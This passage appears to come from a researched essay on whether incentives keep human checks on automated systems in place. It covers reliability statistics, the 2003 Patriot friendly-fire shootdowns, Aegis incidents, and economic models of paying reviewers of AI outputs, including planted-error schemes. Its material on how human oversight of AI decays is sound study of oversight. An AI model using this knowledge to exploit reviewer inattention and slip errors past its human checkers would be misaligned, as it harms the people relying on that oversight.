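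The figure of 299 also assumes that the years are independent, so that a clean year doesn't make the next more likely to be clean. Running 299 copies of a system for one year counts as 299 system-years, but if the copies share a fault that appears only on 29 February, the test will miss it in three years out of four, however many copies run. In the examples in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who assumes independence becomes almost certain that a system is safe as clean tests accumulate. An assessor who doubts independence gains confidence more slowly and eventually starts to lose it, because a very long clean run may be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions.

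The calculation assumes, too, that the system stays the same. Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months. Even at a yearly disaster rate of 10%, each version has a 97% chance of getting through its three months cleanly, and then the company starts again with a different system. Developers naturally expect the new version to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how little this expectation proves. If the old system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

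1 − (1 − p) × c

With p at one in 10,000 and c at 90%, that is about 10%. This figure is extremely pessimistic because it assumes that a new version that is worse than the old one fails every time, which even modest testing would rule out. But even an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can safely claim only that it is as reliable as the old one.

Bishop and colleagues suggest a more practical use of a clean record. A company starts with a few vehicles, and each period without an accident justifies a limited amount of further driving. A larger fleet uses up that allowance faster, so the company has to limit how quickly it adds vehicles. An AI developer could expand the use of a new model in the same way if it left the model unchanged for long enough.

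### How people react to rare accidents

Few people do these sums when deciding whether a check is still worth the trouble. The psychologist Ido Erev reviews the experimental evidence in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. People who read a description of a rare risk tend to give it too much weight at first, but after getting feedback on their choices, most act as if "it won't happen to me".

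In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond to a tax on a risky choice. Their 85 participants chose repeatedly between a safe option and two gambles, one with a 3% chance of an accident and the other with a 6% chance. An accident cost the player 20 points. The points were worth money, so players bore their own losses, but nobody told them the odds. A moderate tax on the less dangerous gamble reduced the accident rate from 1.9% to 1.4%. Doubling the tax brought the rate back up to 1.8%, because many players switched to the more dangerous gamble, which now paid better when there was no accident. Under the higher tax, players still gambled 37% of the time, although both gambles paid on average less than half as much as the safe option.

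This is decent evidence that bearing the full cost doesn't guarantee good choices when accidents are rare. It is also evidence that incentives work, since the moderate tax reduced accidents and the harm from the higher tax faded as players gained experience. But the players had 100 rounds under each tax and saw what every option would have paid. A company deciding whether to drop a check gets far less feedback.

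### Not caring, not knowing and not being able to coordinate

When a human check has lapsed, an outsider often can't tell whether the staff didn't care, didn't know it mattered or couldn't coordinate. The best way to find out is to change one thing at a time and see whether the staff resume the check.

| Cause | What is happening | What should help | What should do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not caring | Staff know the danger but gain by skipping the check | Raising the stakes, for example by making them pay for missed errors | Telling them odds they already know |
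| Not knowing | Staff want safety and think they have it | Supplying information, such as how many planted errors they missed | Raising the stakes without showing them where to look |
| Not being able to coordinate | Each team knows something useful, but nobody can put it together | Changing the structure, for example by making one person responsible for a handover | Raising the stakes for each team separately |

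The best field evidence for not knowing comes from *Learning Through Noticing*, in which Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied Indonesian farmers who grow seaweed by tying pieces of it, called pods, to lines in the sea. Almost all the farmers had an opinion about how far apart to tie the pods, but about 85% didn't know how big their own pods were. Trials on the farmers' own plots suggested that their spacing was close to the best but their pod size was far from it.

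The farmers had a strong incentive to get pod size right, because their own income depended on it. Taking part in the trials barely changed their pod sizes, even though it showed them the relevant data. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary of how yield varied with pod size. Their incentives were the same before and after, so the information in the summary must have made the difference. Seaweed farming isn't a critical task, but farmers can learn from a new harvest every season, while an organisation guarding against a rare disaster has much less experience to learn from.

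The timing of information may also matter. According to *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016), earlier research found that describing the odds of a rare event affected people's choices more when they had little experience. A company would then do better to tell new reviewers how often the AI makes serious mistakes, before a long period without one persuades them that it makes none.

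Coordination problems need a different remedy. Vaughan recounts that on the eve of the Challenger launch, the contractor's managers left the conference call to confer, overruled their engineers and came back recommending a launch. People at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that those people had been expecting a cancellation. Threatening everyone on the call with dismissal might have led someone to ask what the others thought, but the threat alone would not have given either group that information.

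That last possibility is a problem for the test in the table. If higher stakes lead people to ask questions, a company that raises the stakes may restore a check that ignorance or poor coordination had weakened, so success with one intervention doesn't prove which cause was at work. Failure is more informative, because if the stakes rise a lot and nothing improves, the staff's indifference probably wasn't the main problem.

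### When every cause counts as an incentive

Any mistake can be attributed to incentives if the word is defined broadly enough. A defender of the incentive claim could say that the farmers were responding to an incentive, because measuring pods takes effort and they didn't think it was worth it. The economist Richard Langlois remarks in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality* that by self-interested behaviour "one really means purposeful behavior". If "incentive" is defined that broadly, everything people do on purpose follows from their incentives, and no accident could count against the claim.

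Vaughan makes a similar complaint about the amoral calculator model, which she describes as "often invoked or assumed as an explanation but seldom tested". She cites a review by the criminologist Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two cases that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. This is evidence against the amoral calculator model, but weaker evidence against explanations based on incentives in general, because people can respond to incentives without calculating. The walkers in Reason's park respond to the length of the path without doing a cost-benefit analysis.

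The claim stays testable if investigators judge incentives by what decision-makers actually gain or lose, whatever they believe. By that standard, the seaweed farmers had sound incentives to get pod size right, but they still got it wrong for years.

The incentive side's best answer is that people partly control what they know. People with more at stake have more reason to pay for information, like the imaginary cloud company deciding whether to test its AI. Economists have a well-developed theory of this, in which people attend to something when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Companies can also buy expertise that an Indonesian farmer can't. On this view, ignorance often results from bad incentives, and sound ones would remove much of it.

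Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, accept that people weigh the benefits of attention against the effort, but point out that they estimate those benefits using beliefs that may be wrong. In their example, a patient who takes a useless cold medicine is sure that she rarely recovers quickly without it, so she tracks how fast she recovers only when she takes it. She therefore misses the evidence from her other colds that would correct her. Some errors of this kind persist however much the person cares about the outcome.

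More harmful mistakes can even last longer than less harmful ones, because a company that considers a danger negligible won't measure it, while one that only slightly underestimates the danger may still do so. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues add that handing decisions to an algorithm can hide an error, because the algorithm solves the problem it was given and the person never finds out that it was the wrong problem.

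Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' model is theoretical, and it makes the strong assumption that the person gives the truth no chance at all. They acknowledge that someone with even the slightest doubt would eventually discover the mistake. The incentive side may therefore be right in the long run about a company that is merely overconfident. But if the evidence consists of disasters that happen once a century, the company could take a very long time to discover its mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues see more promise in newcomers and outside consultants, who may examine things that insiders consider settled.

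A regulator could test this disagreement by raising the stakes for some companies and not others, then recording what each group spends on audits, planted errors and outside reviewers, and what faults these reveal. If the companies with more at stake start looking in new places and find faults they had missed, the incentive side is right that sound incentives can cure ignorance. If they only do more of the same checks, and outsiders keep finding faults that those checks miss, the companies needed someone to tell them where to look.

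## Patriot missile crews: early delegation despite strong reasons for caution

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews were there to protect coalition forces, and their commanders had strong reason to avoid killing allies. Army tests had also shown that the system could confuse aircraft with missiles. The case looks like a counterexample to the strong version of the incentive claim, because an organisation with a lot to lose delegated a critical task against the evidence. A defender of the claim can reply that the Army was right to risk a few friendly aircraft to stop enemy missiles.

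A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, and a battalion headquarters directs several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out targets but a person must authorise each shot, which is known as having a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, which is known as having a human on the loop.

### A mode designed for nuclear war

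Much of the inside history comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the rules Patriot's automatic mode used for attacking targets came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify.

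Hawley and his colleagues found the automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations poorly. When the Army first deployed Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the mode. The Army kept the mode because it was already available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to approve each step of the response, so Patriot operators switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. According to Hawley, the Army came home "very full of itself" and grew complacent about the mode.

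The Army's confidence was hard to justify even then, because experts disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. One Scud that it failed to intercept hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recounts that a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

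In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation for another Army project and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He wrote a paper and raised the matter with the developers of the system and its training, but "got nowhere". About 12 years later, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A specialist on the investigating team said the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war.

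This account is Hawley's own, and he is not a neutral witness because his warnings came true. He doesn't claim to have foreseen the particular accidents, and says his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often they will make them.

The evidence for the other warnings comes from test reports rather than Hawley's memory of 1992. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed two decades of these reports and found that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) The developers never fully fixed the problem, and the Army left it out of operators' training. Hawley also criticises his own profession, which he says "missed the elephants in the middle of the room".

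By 2002 the Army had reversed its original position. Kahn and colleagues report that official guidance that year made automatic engagement the default. The change was partly reasonable, since Patriot's main job was now to stop ballistic missiles. But after 1991 the Army also gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, while asking them to supervise a more complicated machine. Hawley says the change happened "by degrees". It resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA more than practical drift, because the Army rewrote its guidance and the crews followed it.

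### The Tornado

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them.

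The system sent an electronic challenge, and the aircraft didn't reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The aircraft should also have been able to identify itself with simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

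The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado also fitted it. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed the definition to match the known threat from Iraq.

The crew fired, as the rules of engagement allowed them to do in self-defence, and both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry considered them fully trained, although their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

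It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry says about a minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see, but in ten seconds the crew could do little except accept or reject the computer's answer.

According to the British account, people made the final decision to launch. Kahn and colleagues also report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Human approval therefore doesn't prevent this kind of accident if the Army has trained the person giving it to trust the computer.

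The crew's own incentives also favoured firing, because they might die if they waited and the missile was real, while someone else would die if they fired at a friendly aircraft. A defender of the incentive claim could fairly call this an externality. It helps explain why the crew fired, but not why the Army sent them to war with an overly broad definition and no codes.

### An order to get ready

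Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts this among Patriot's friendly-fire incidents, which gives three in 12 engagements, or 25%. The more common figure is 18%, which is based only on Patriot's own shots. American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war, and two were friendly aircraft.

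The second of these was a US Navy F/A-18, in early April. By then commanders had seen what the automatic mode could do, and they wanted another check before any missile was fired. They left the mode on but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target and decide to attack it, but no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

Then the screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars, and Ding explains that Patriot radars near each other could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

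At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer running the battle, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare in case he decided to fire. But they were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only having their launchers on standby kept them from firing. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The tactical director either didn't know this would happen or had forgotten it under pressure.

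The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker to steer the last part of the way. It flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, detected nothing there and picked up the F/A-18. The pilot died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

The standby arrangement was sensible but had a serious flaw. In automatic mode, a launcher would fire once it was ready, so making it ready also meant agreeing to fire. Everyone involved probably knew this, but the safeguard depended on their remembering it in the few seconds when they believed a missile was coming.

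An Army board of inquiry found that the tactical director had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement, and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and that in both shootdowns the crews "did what they had been trained to do". A reprimand might make the next tactical director more nervous, but it wouldn't help that person know which mode the batteries were in.

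### Weapon Safe and the training that stayed the same

The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with an interlock called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the system can't attack a target until an operator explicitly consents. Crews can now be ordered to ready the launchers without also freeing them to fire.

Weapon Safe would probably have saved the F/A-18, or at least given the tactical director his second look. Whether it would have saved the Tornado is much less clear, because the Patriot crew in that case believed a missile was about to hit them and would very likely have consented to firing.

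To help crews avoid that kind of mistake, Hawley's team wanted them to develop expertise. The Army's board had criticised training that rewarded "rote drills" over judgement, and it considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The team ran a trial course with expert instructors and repeated practice on hard cases. The trial went well, and the Army began letting units acquire the extra training equipment. But it did little to adopt the new teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

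The Army's personnel system also made it harder for crews to gain expertise. It takes several years of full-time work to become even reasonably competent at running a Patriot battle, and routine transfers often moved people on before then.

In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software intended partly to correct the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley, whose team observed the training beforehand, reports that the crews completed their scheduled exercises without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units still included the usual assurances that all was well with the system. People involved in earlier versions had often dismissed such problems as training issues to fix later, but most were never fixed.

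Some changes lasted. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, increased supervision of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the computer's classification of a target. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer, that crews still didn't stay in their jobs long enough, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't go as planned.

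The Army had strong reasons to fix the problem after three deaths and an embarrassing inquiry, but it did best on the reforms that involved equipment. It could install Weapon Safe once, while longer training and postings would have required lasting changes in how it managed people.

### Trust, training or software

The history fits well with the explanation that the Army came to trust Patriot because it had succeeded, which doesn't require anyone to have been careless about human life. The computer's rules for attacking targets came from a system built for nuclear war, and Hawley thinks the Army never fully grasped how much nuclear war differed from the crowded airspace where Patriot operated. The Army's main evidence for relying on those rules was a short war in which Patriot hit no friendly aircraft. The British inquiry, the Army's board and Hawley all say the Army had taught crews to trust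 the system.

Poor training explains part of the rest, though the content of the training seems to have mattered more than the amount. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had finished their course, which taught them to shoot quickly. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time and little information to use in overruling the computer. That seems too pessimistic if the crew really had a minute, since waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown.

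Ding's own explanation starts earlier, with how the military buys software. A contractor typically writes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system, and the soldiers who will use it have little say until near the end. By then it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army deployed it anyway because it had already spent the money.

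Ding contrasts this with software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights out of Kabul in August 2021. A unit called Kessel Run had developed it with constant feedback from users, and when the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. This is a useful example of feedback working, but the evacuation lasted only 17 days, and the software was used to schedule aircraft, not to decide whether to shoot them down.

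The software theory explains well why the Army left a known fault in place. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly in the war and in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. But faulty development doesn't explain why commanders made automatic fire the default, or why a battery went to war without its codes or its radio equipment. Ding also accepts that the ghost track fits a rival theory, in which complex systems fail through combinations of events that are hard to foresee.

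Hawley's account is also consistent with incentives playing some part. Contractors make money from the established way of developing software and have little reason to change it. Programme managers, Hawley says, mostly watch the schedule and the budget. Although nobody gained from the death of the F/A-18's pilot, some people may have gained from avoiding an expensive redesign years earlier. This supports the modest version of the incentive claim, but it supports the strong version only if better contracts would also have changed what the Army taught its crews.

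### The Navy's version of the same machine

The US Navy has a similar system called Aegis, so we can ask how much depends on the organisation. Kahn and colleagues compared the two function by function. Both can identify targets automatically, recommend that a person fire, or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes.

The Navy used its Aegis system more cautiously. Several qualified sailors help identify each target, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working and advised crews to send other aircraft to look. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy leaned towards human judgement and the Army towards the machine.

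The manual is weaker evidence than it first appears because it also told crews that they "must assume that the contact is an enemy" if time was short and no correct reply came. A Patriot crew could have followed the same advice and shot down the Tornado.

The Navy's approach had its own disaster on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Altitude data from the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

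Ding argues that the display helped mislead the operators. It didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to work this out in the middle of a battle by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor who had served on ships with earlier versions of the technology, had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, and ended up screaming at his boss about it.

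The system may also have confused the crew by changing the airliner's track number. According to a later reconstruction, Aegis then reassigned the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have got information about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

The crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust the computer's altitude reading, while more doubt about the computer's classification would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, therefore can't prevent both errors. Crews need to know which outputs are reliable and under what conditions, and they need a display that lets them check quickly.

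The comparison also can't show which approach is safer. Army crews sat in a van with a narrow view of the battle, while Aegis crews had more people and more information. The two systems had different missions, and there were too few accidents to estimate a rate. A manual from 1991 also doesn't show how the Navy had trained the Vincennes crew three years earlier.

A more recent Aegis accident involved other failures. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group and narrowly missed another. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The data link between the ships and aircraft had gone down for about three hours that evening, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks without a proper fix. The Gettysburg's crew believed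 that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed.

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and he lost his command. The Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" from others on the cruiser, according to Janes. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The mistake resembles the AWACS crew's misplaced confidence in 1994 more than automation bias, because the cruiser's crew relied on a picture of the airspace that nobody had checked.

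### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Patriot is an obvious possible cause whenever a friendly aircraft is lost near the Gulf. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake, which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground.

Within a day, people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and no longer favoured the ground-missile theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal reported the same, citing three people familiar with the early findings. TWZ, a military news site, noted that the damage to one of the downed aircraft was consistent with an attack from the air.

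Official data still don't establish who fired. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* that by September the Congressional Research Service was listing the three jets as lost to friendly fire. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, describes a June state television appearance by three men who said they were Iranian pilots. They claimed that their own raid had confused a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, though they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

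If a Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down the F-15Es, the incident is not evidence about delegating decisions to machines and should not be added to Patriot's record. The same goes for an American F-16 whose pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Central Command's preliminary finding is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". This finding does not show whether automation played any part.

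### Were the losses worth accepting?

The Army may not have delegated to Patriot too early, which is the best reply for those who think sound incentives prevent premature delegation. An organisation that bears all the consequences of a decision, good and bad, will still accept some accidents if avoiding them would leave it worse off. In 2003, Patriot attacked all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, and judged the missile defence "a substantial success". None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

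This reply has some force. The Scud that hit Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 people, while the two shootdowns in 2003 killed three. Counting only lives, an 11% chance of preventing another strike like Dhahran would offset three deaths. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, which might have killed many more. A crew that had to approve every step could plausibly have let one of the nine missiles through.

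The reply is weaker if the Army could have stopped the missiles without the accidents. Patriot could have succeeded against ballistic missiles with a narrower definition of anti-radiation missiles and with the identification codes included. A better interlock would have given the tactical director the second look he wanted. The Defense Science Board suggested another simple precaution, safe corridors for aircraft returning to base. The need to stop missiles justifies, at most, the accidents that would have happened even with such measures.

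The automatic mode was also a poor match for the 2003 war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot attacked nine missiles, a ratio of roughly 4,600 to one. At that ratio, a system that mistook just one flight in 4,600 for a missile would fire at as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. If there had been 90 missiles instead of nine, the same error rate would have meant firing at one friendly aircraft for every ten missiles. The Defense Science Board, which put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, thought a largely automatic system made sense against heavy missile attacks but suited the conditions of 2003 badly. It recommended giving operators more control.

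There is also little sign that anybody made this trade deliberately. Commanders who had decided to risk friendly aircraft would have wanted their crews to know which aircraft the system was likely to misread. Instead, according to Hawley, the Army let its crews keep believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Pentagon has kept the panel's full report and the Army's inquiry classified, and these may record a deliberate decision. On the public evidence, the Army seems more likely to have underestimated the danger, like the imaginary cloud company, than to have measured it and decided to go ahead.

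The strong version of the claim could still hold if the Army's incentives were unsound. The dead airmen were from the Royal Air Force and the US Navy, while the Army's air defence branch got the credit for stopping missiles. This externality was real but can't explain everything, because the Army was defending the same coalition and faced investigation by its allies and its own government if it shot down friendly aircraft. Hawley's account also suggests Army officers ignored the warnings because they thought the system worked. Charging the branch for every lost aircraft would have helped only if it had led those officers to doubt the system before the war.

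After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled air defence in the war, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. The Army had delegated too much to the machine, but the Air Force may have overcorrected by giving the crews too little authority. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so nobody found out whether the new rule would have let any through.

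## Whether pay and accountability can keep human overseers attentive

The Patriot crews believed that their own lives depended on how they responded to the computer. Most people who check an AI's work have much less at stake. A physician who samples prescription renewals, or an engineer who approves an AI's changes to a live system, reads hundreds of outputs that are nearly all correct and is in no physical danger after missing a bad one. Their employer could pay them for catching mistakes or hold them accountable for the ones they miss. Either seems to cost little compared with a disaster, but paying for accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves.

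### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. As the AI's errors become rarer, a reviewer loses less by approving everything, so the employer has to offer more to make checking worthwhile. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures.

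*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models how pay affects a reviewer's effort. In a simple version of the model, the AI gets each output wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the share of the AI's errors they catch. This effort is as unpleasant to them as losing e²/2 dollars. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays the reviewer R dollars for each output that turns out to be correct.

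If the reviewer increases their effort by a tiny amount Δ, the chance of a correct output rises by p × Δ, which earns them R × p × Δ on average. The extra effort costs them e × Δ. They stop when the two are equal, at

e = R × p

The table shows what an employer must pay for reviewers to catch half of the errors.

| AI's error rate (p) | Reward per correct output (R) | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | Total pay per error caught |
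|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | 500 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | 50 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | 5 | about $1 million |

When the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the reward has to be ten times as large, so each caught error costs about a hundred times as much.

Hardly any of this money compensates the reviewer for effort. Just 12.5 cents per output would make up for the effort of catching half of the errors. The employer pays $500 because it has to reward every correct output, including the 999 in 1,000 that would have been correct without review. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to keep the worker from shirking.

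This matters for the strong version of the incentive claim. Suppose each missed error costs a firm $100,000 and the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time. A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves the firm $50 per output on average, which is 400 times what the effort costs the reviewer. But the firm has to pay about $500 per output to get that effort, so it drops the check, even though it bears the whole loss and knows the true odds. A defender of the claim can correctly reply that the reviewer's incentives are unsound because the reviewer doesn't bear the loss, but the firm would have to pay that $500 per output to make them sound through pay.

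### Cleverer bonuses

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the average payment needed to sustain any given level of effort must grow at least as fast as 1/p. Random spot checks don't help, because an AI that is nearly always right will nearly always be right on the outputs an employer checks.

They also prove that, as errors become rarer, pay must grow without limit under any other rule based only on which outputs were correct, as long as getting more of them right never reduces pay. This covers bonuses for reaching a target and payments for agreeing with other reviewers, but the minimum they establish for these rules grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it rises with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. That logarithm only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

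The employer could lower this cost if it can judge more outputs together as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and the employer pays about $824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs in which no error gets through. A reviewer who approves everything has a 37% chance of a clean batch, while one who catches half of the errors has a 61% chance. In the model, that difference is just enough to make catching half of the errors worthwhile for the reviewer, and the average cost is 50 cents per output instead of $500.

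But before the bonus can be paid, someone has to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, which may mean repeating the whole review. The batches also have to get longer as the AI improves. At one error in a million, a batch would be a million outputs, and a reviewer who checks 200 a day would wait about 20 years for the bonus.

### Fines

Both theorems assume that pay can't be negative. If the employer can take money away, it no longer has to reward all the outputs that the AI got right by itself. Suppose it pays a flat wage and fines the reviewer F dollars for each error that gets through. The same reasoning as before gives e = F × p, so making the reviewer catch half of the errors takes a fine of $5 at an error rate of 10%, $500 at 0.1%, and $500,000 at one in a million. The reviewer pays an average of 25 cents per output in fines in every case, because the fines become rarer as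 they get bigger. The employer can add that amount to the wage and get it back in fines.

But few reviewers could pay $500,000. If a reviewer has only $5,000 to lose, the fine is in effect $5,000, and when one case in a million contains an error, they will catch only 0.5% of the errors. Likewise, a firm that causes a disaster larger than its own value escapes liability for the excess.

Dismissal has the same limit. Suppose losing the job would be as bad for a reviewer as losing $50,000. The threat of dismissal would be more than enough to make them check everything carefully at an error rate of 0.1%, but at one in a million they would catch only 5% of the errors. These figures also assume that every missed error is discovered and that the employer can trace it to the person who approved it. If only one in ten is discovered and traced, the fine has to be ten times as large to have the same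 effect.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution, which is to plant errors deliberately. They call these sentinel tasks. The employer picks a random share of the tasks, makes the AI's output wrong in each of them, and pays the reviewer a bonus for every planted error that they catch. The reviewer can't tell which tasks these are, so they have to check all of them. In the simple model, effort equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the bonus. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of $10,

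e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the reviewer catches half of the errors whether the AI is wrong once in ten outputs or once in a million, and the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per output. Someone who approves everything will usually pass a random spot check but will miss every planted error.

The bonus also doesn't depend on how good the reviewer thinks the AI is, which helps because reviewers may never find out. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate. But *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people who supervise a machine can remain unsure indefinitely whether it is better than they are. With planted errors, the employer can tell reviewers how many there will be.

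The scheme's main weakness is that reviewers may recognise planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues think the best planted errors are mistakes that the AI made in the past and people corrected, because they look like any other output. There may be too few of these. An employer can invent many more, but reviewers may learn to spot the invented ones. The scheme still works, though less strongly, if reviewers can only guess which tasks are planted. It also works when planted errors are easy to correct, as in proofreading, where most of the work is finding the error.

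A more serious limitation for critical tasks is that an employer can plant only the kinds of error someone has already thought of. Reviewers who earn bonuses for finding planted errors will get better at finding those kinds, but may not get better at noticing a fault that the AI has never shown before.

Yin and colleagues also tested their method on an opinion survey and on protein data, using it to decide which items people should label and how much to pay them. It cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on the survey and 70% on the protein data. But they assumed in these tests that labellers' effort follows the model's formula, so the results aren't evidence about how people respond to planted errors.

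### Choosing a worse AI

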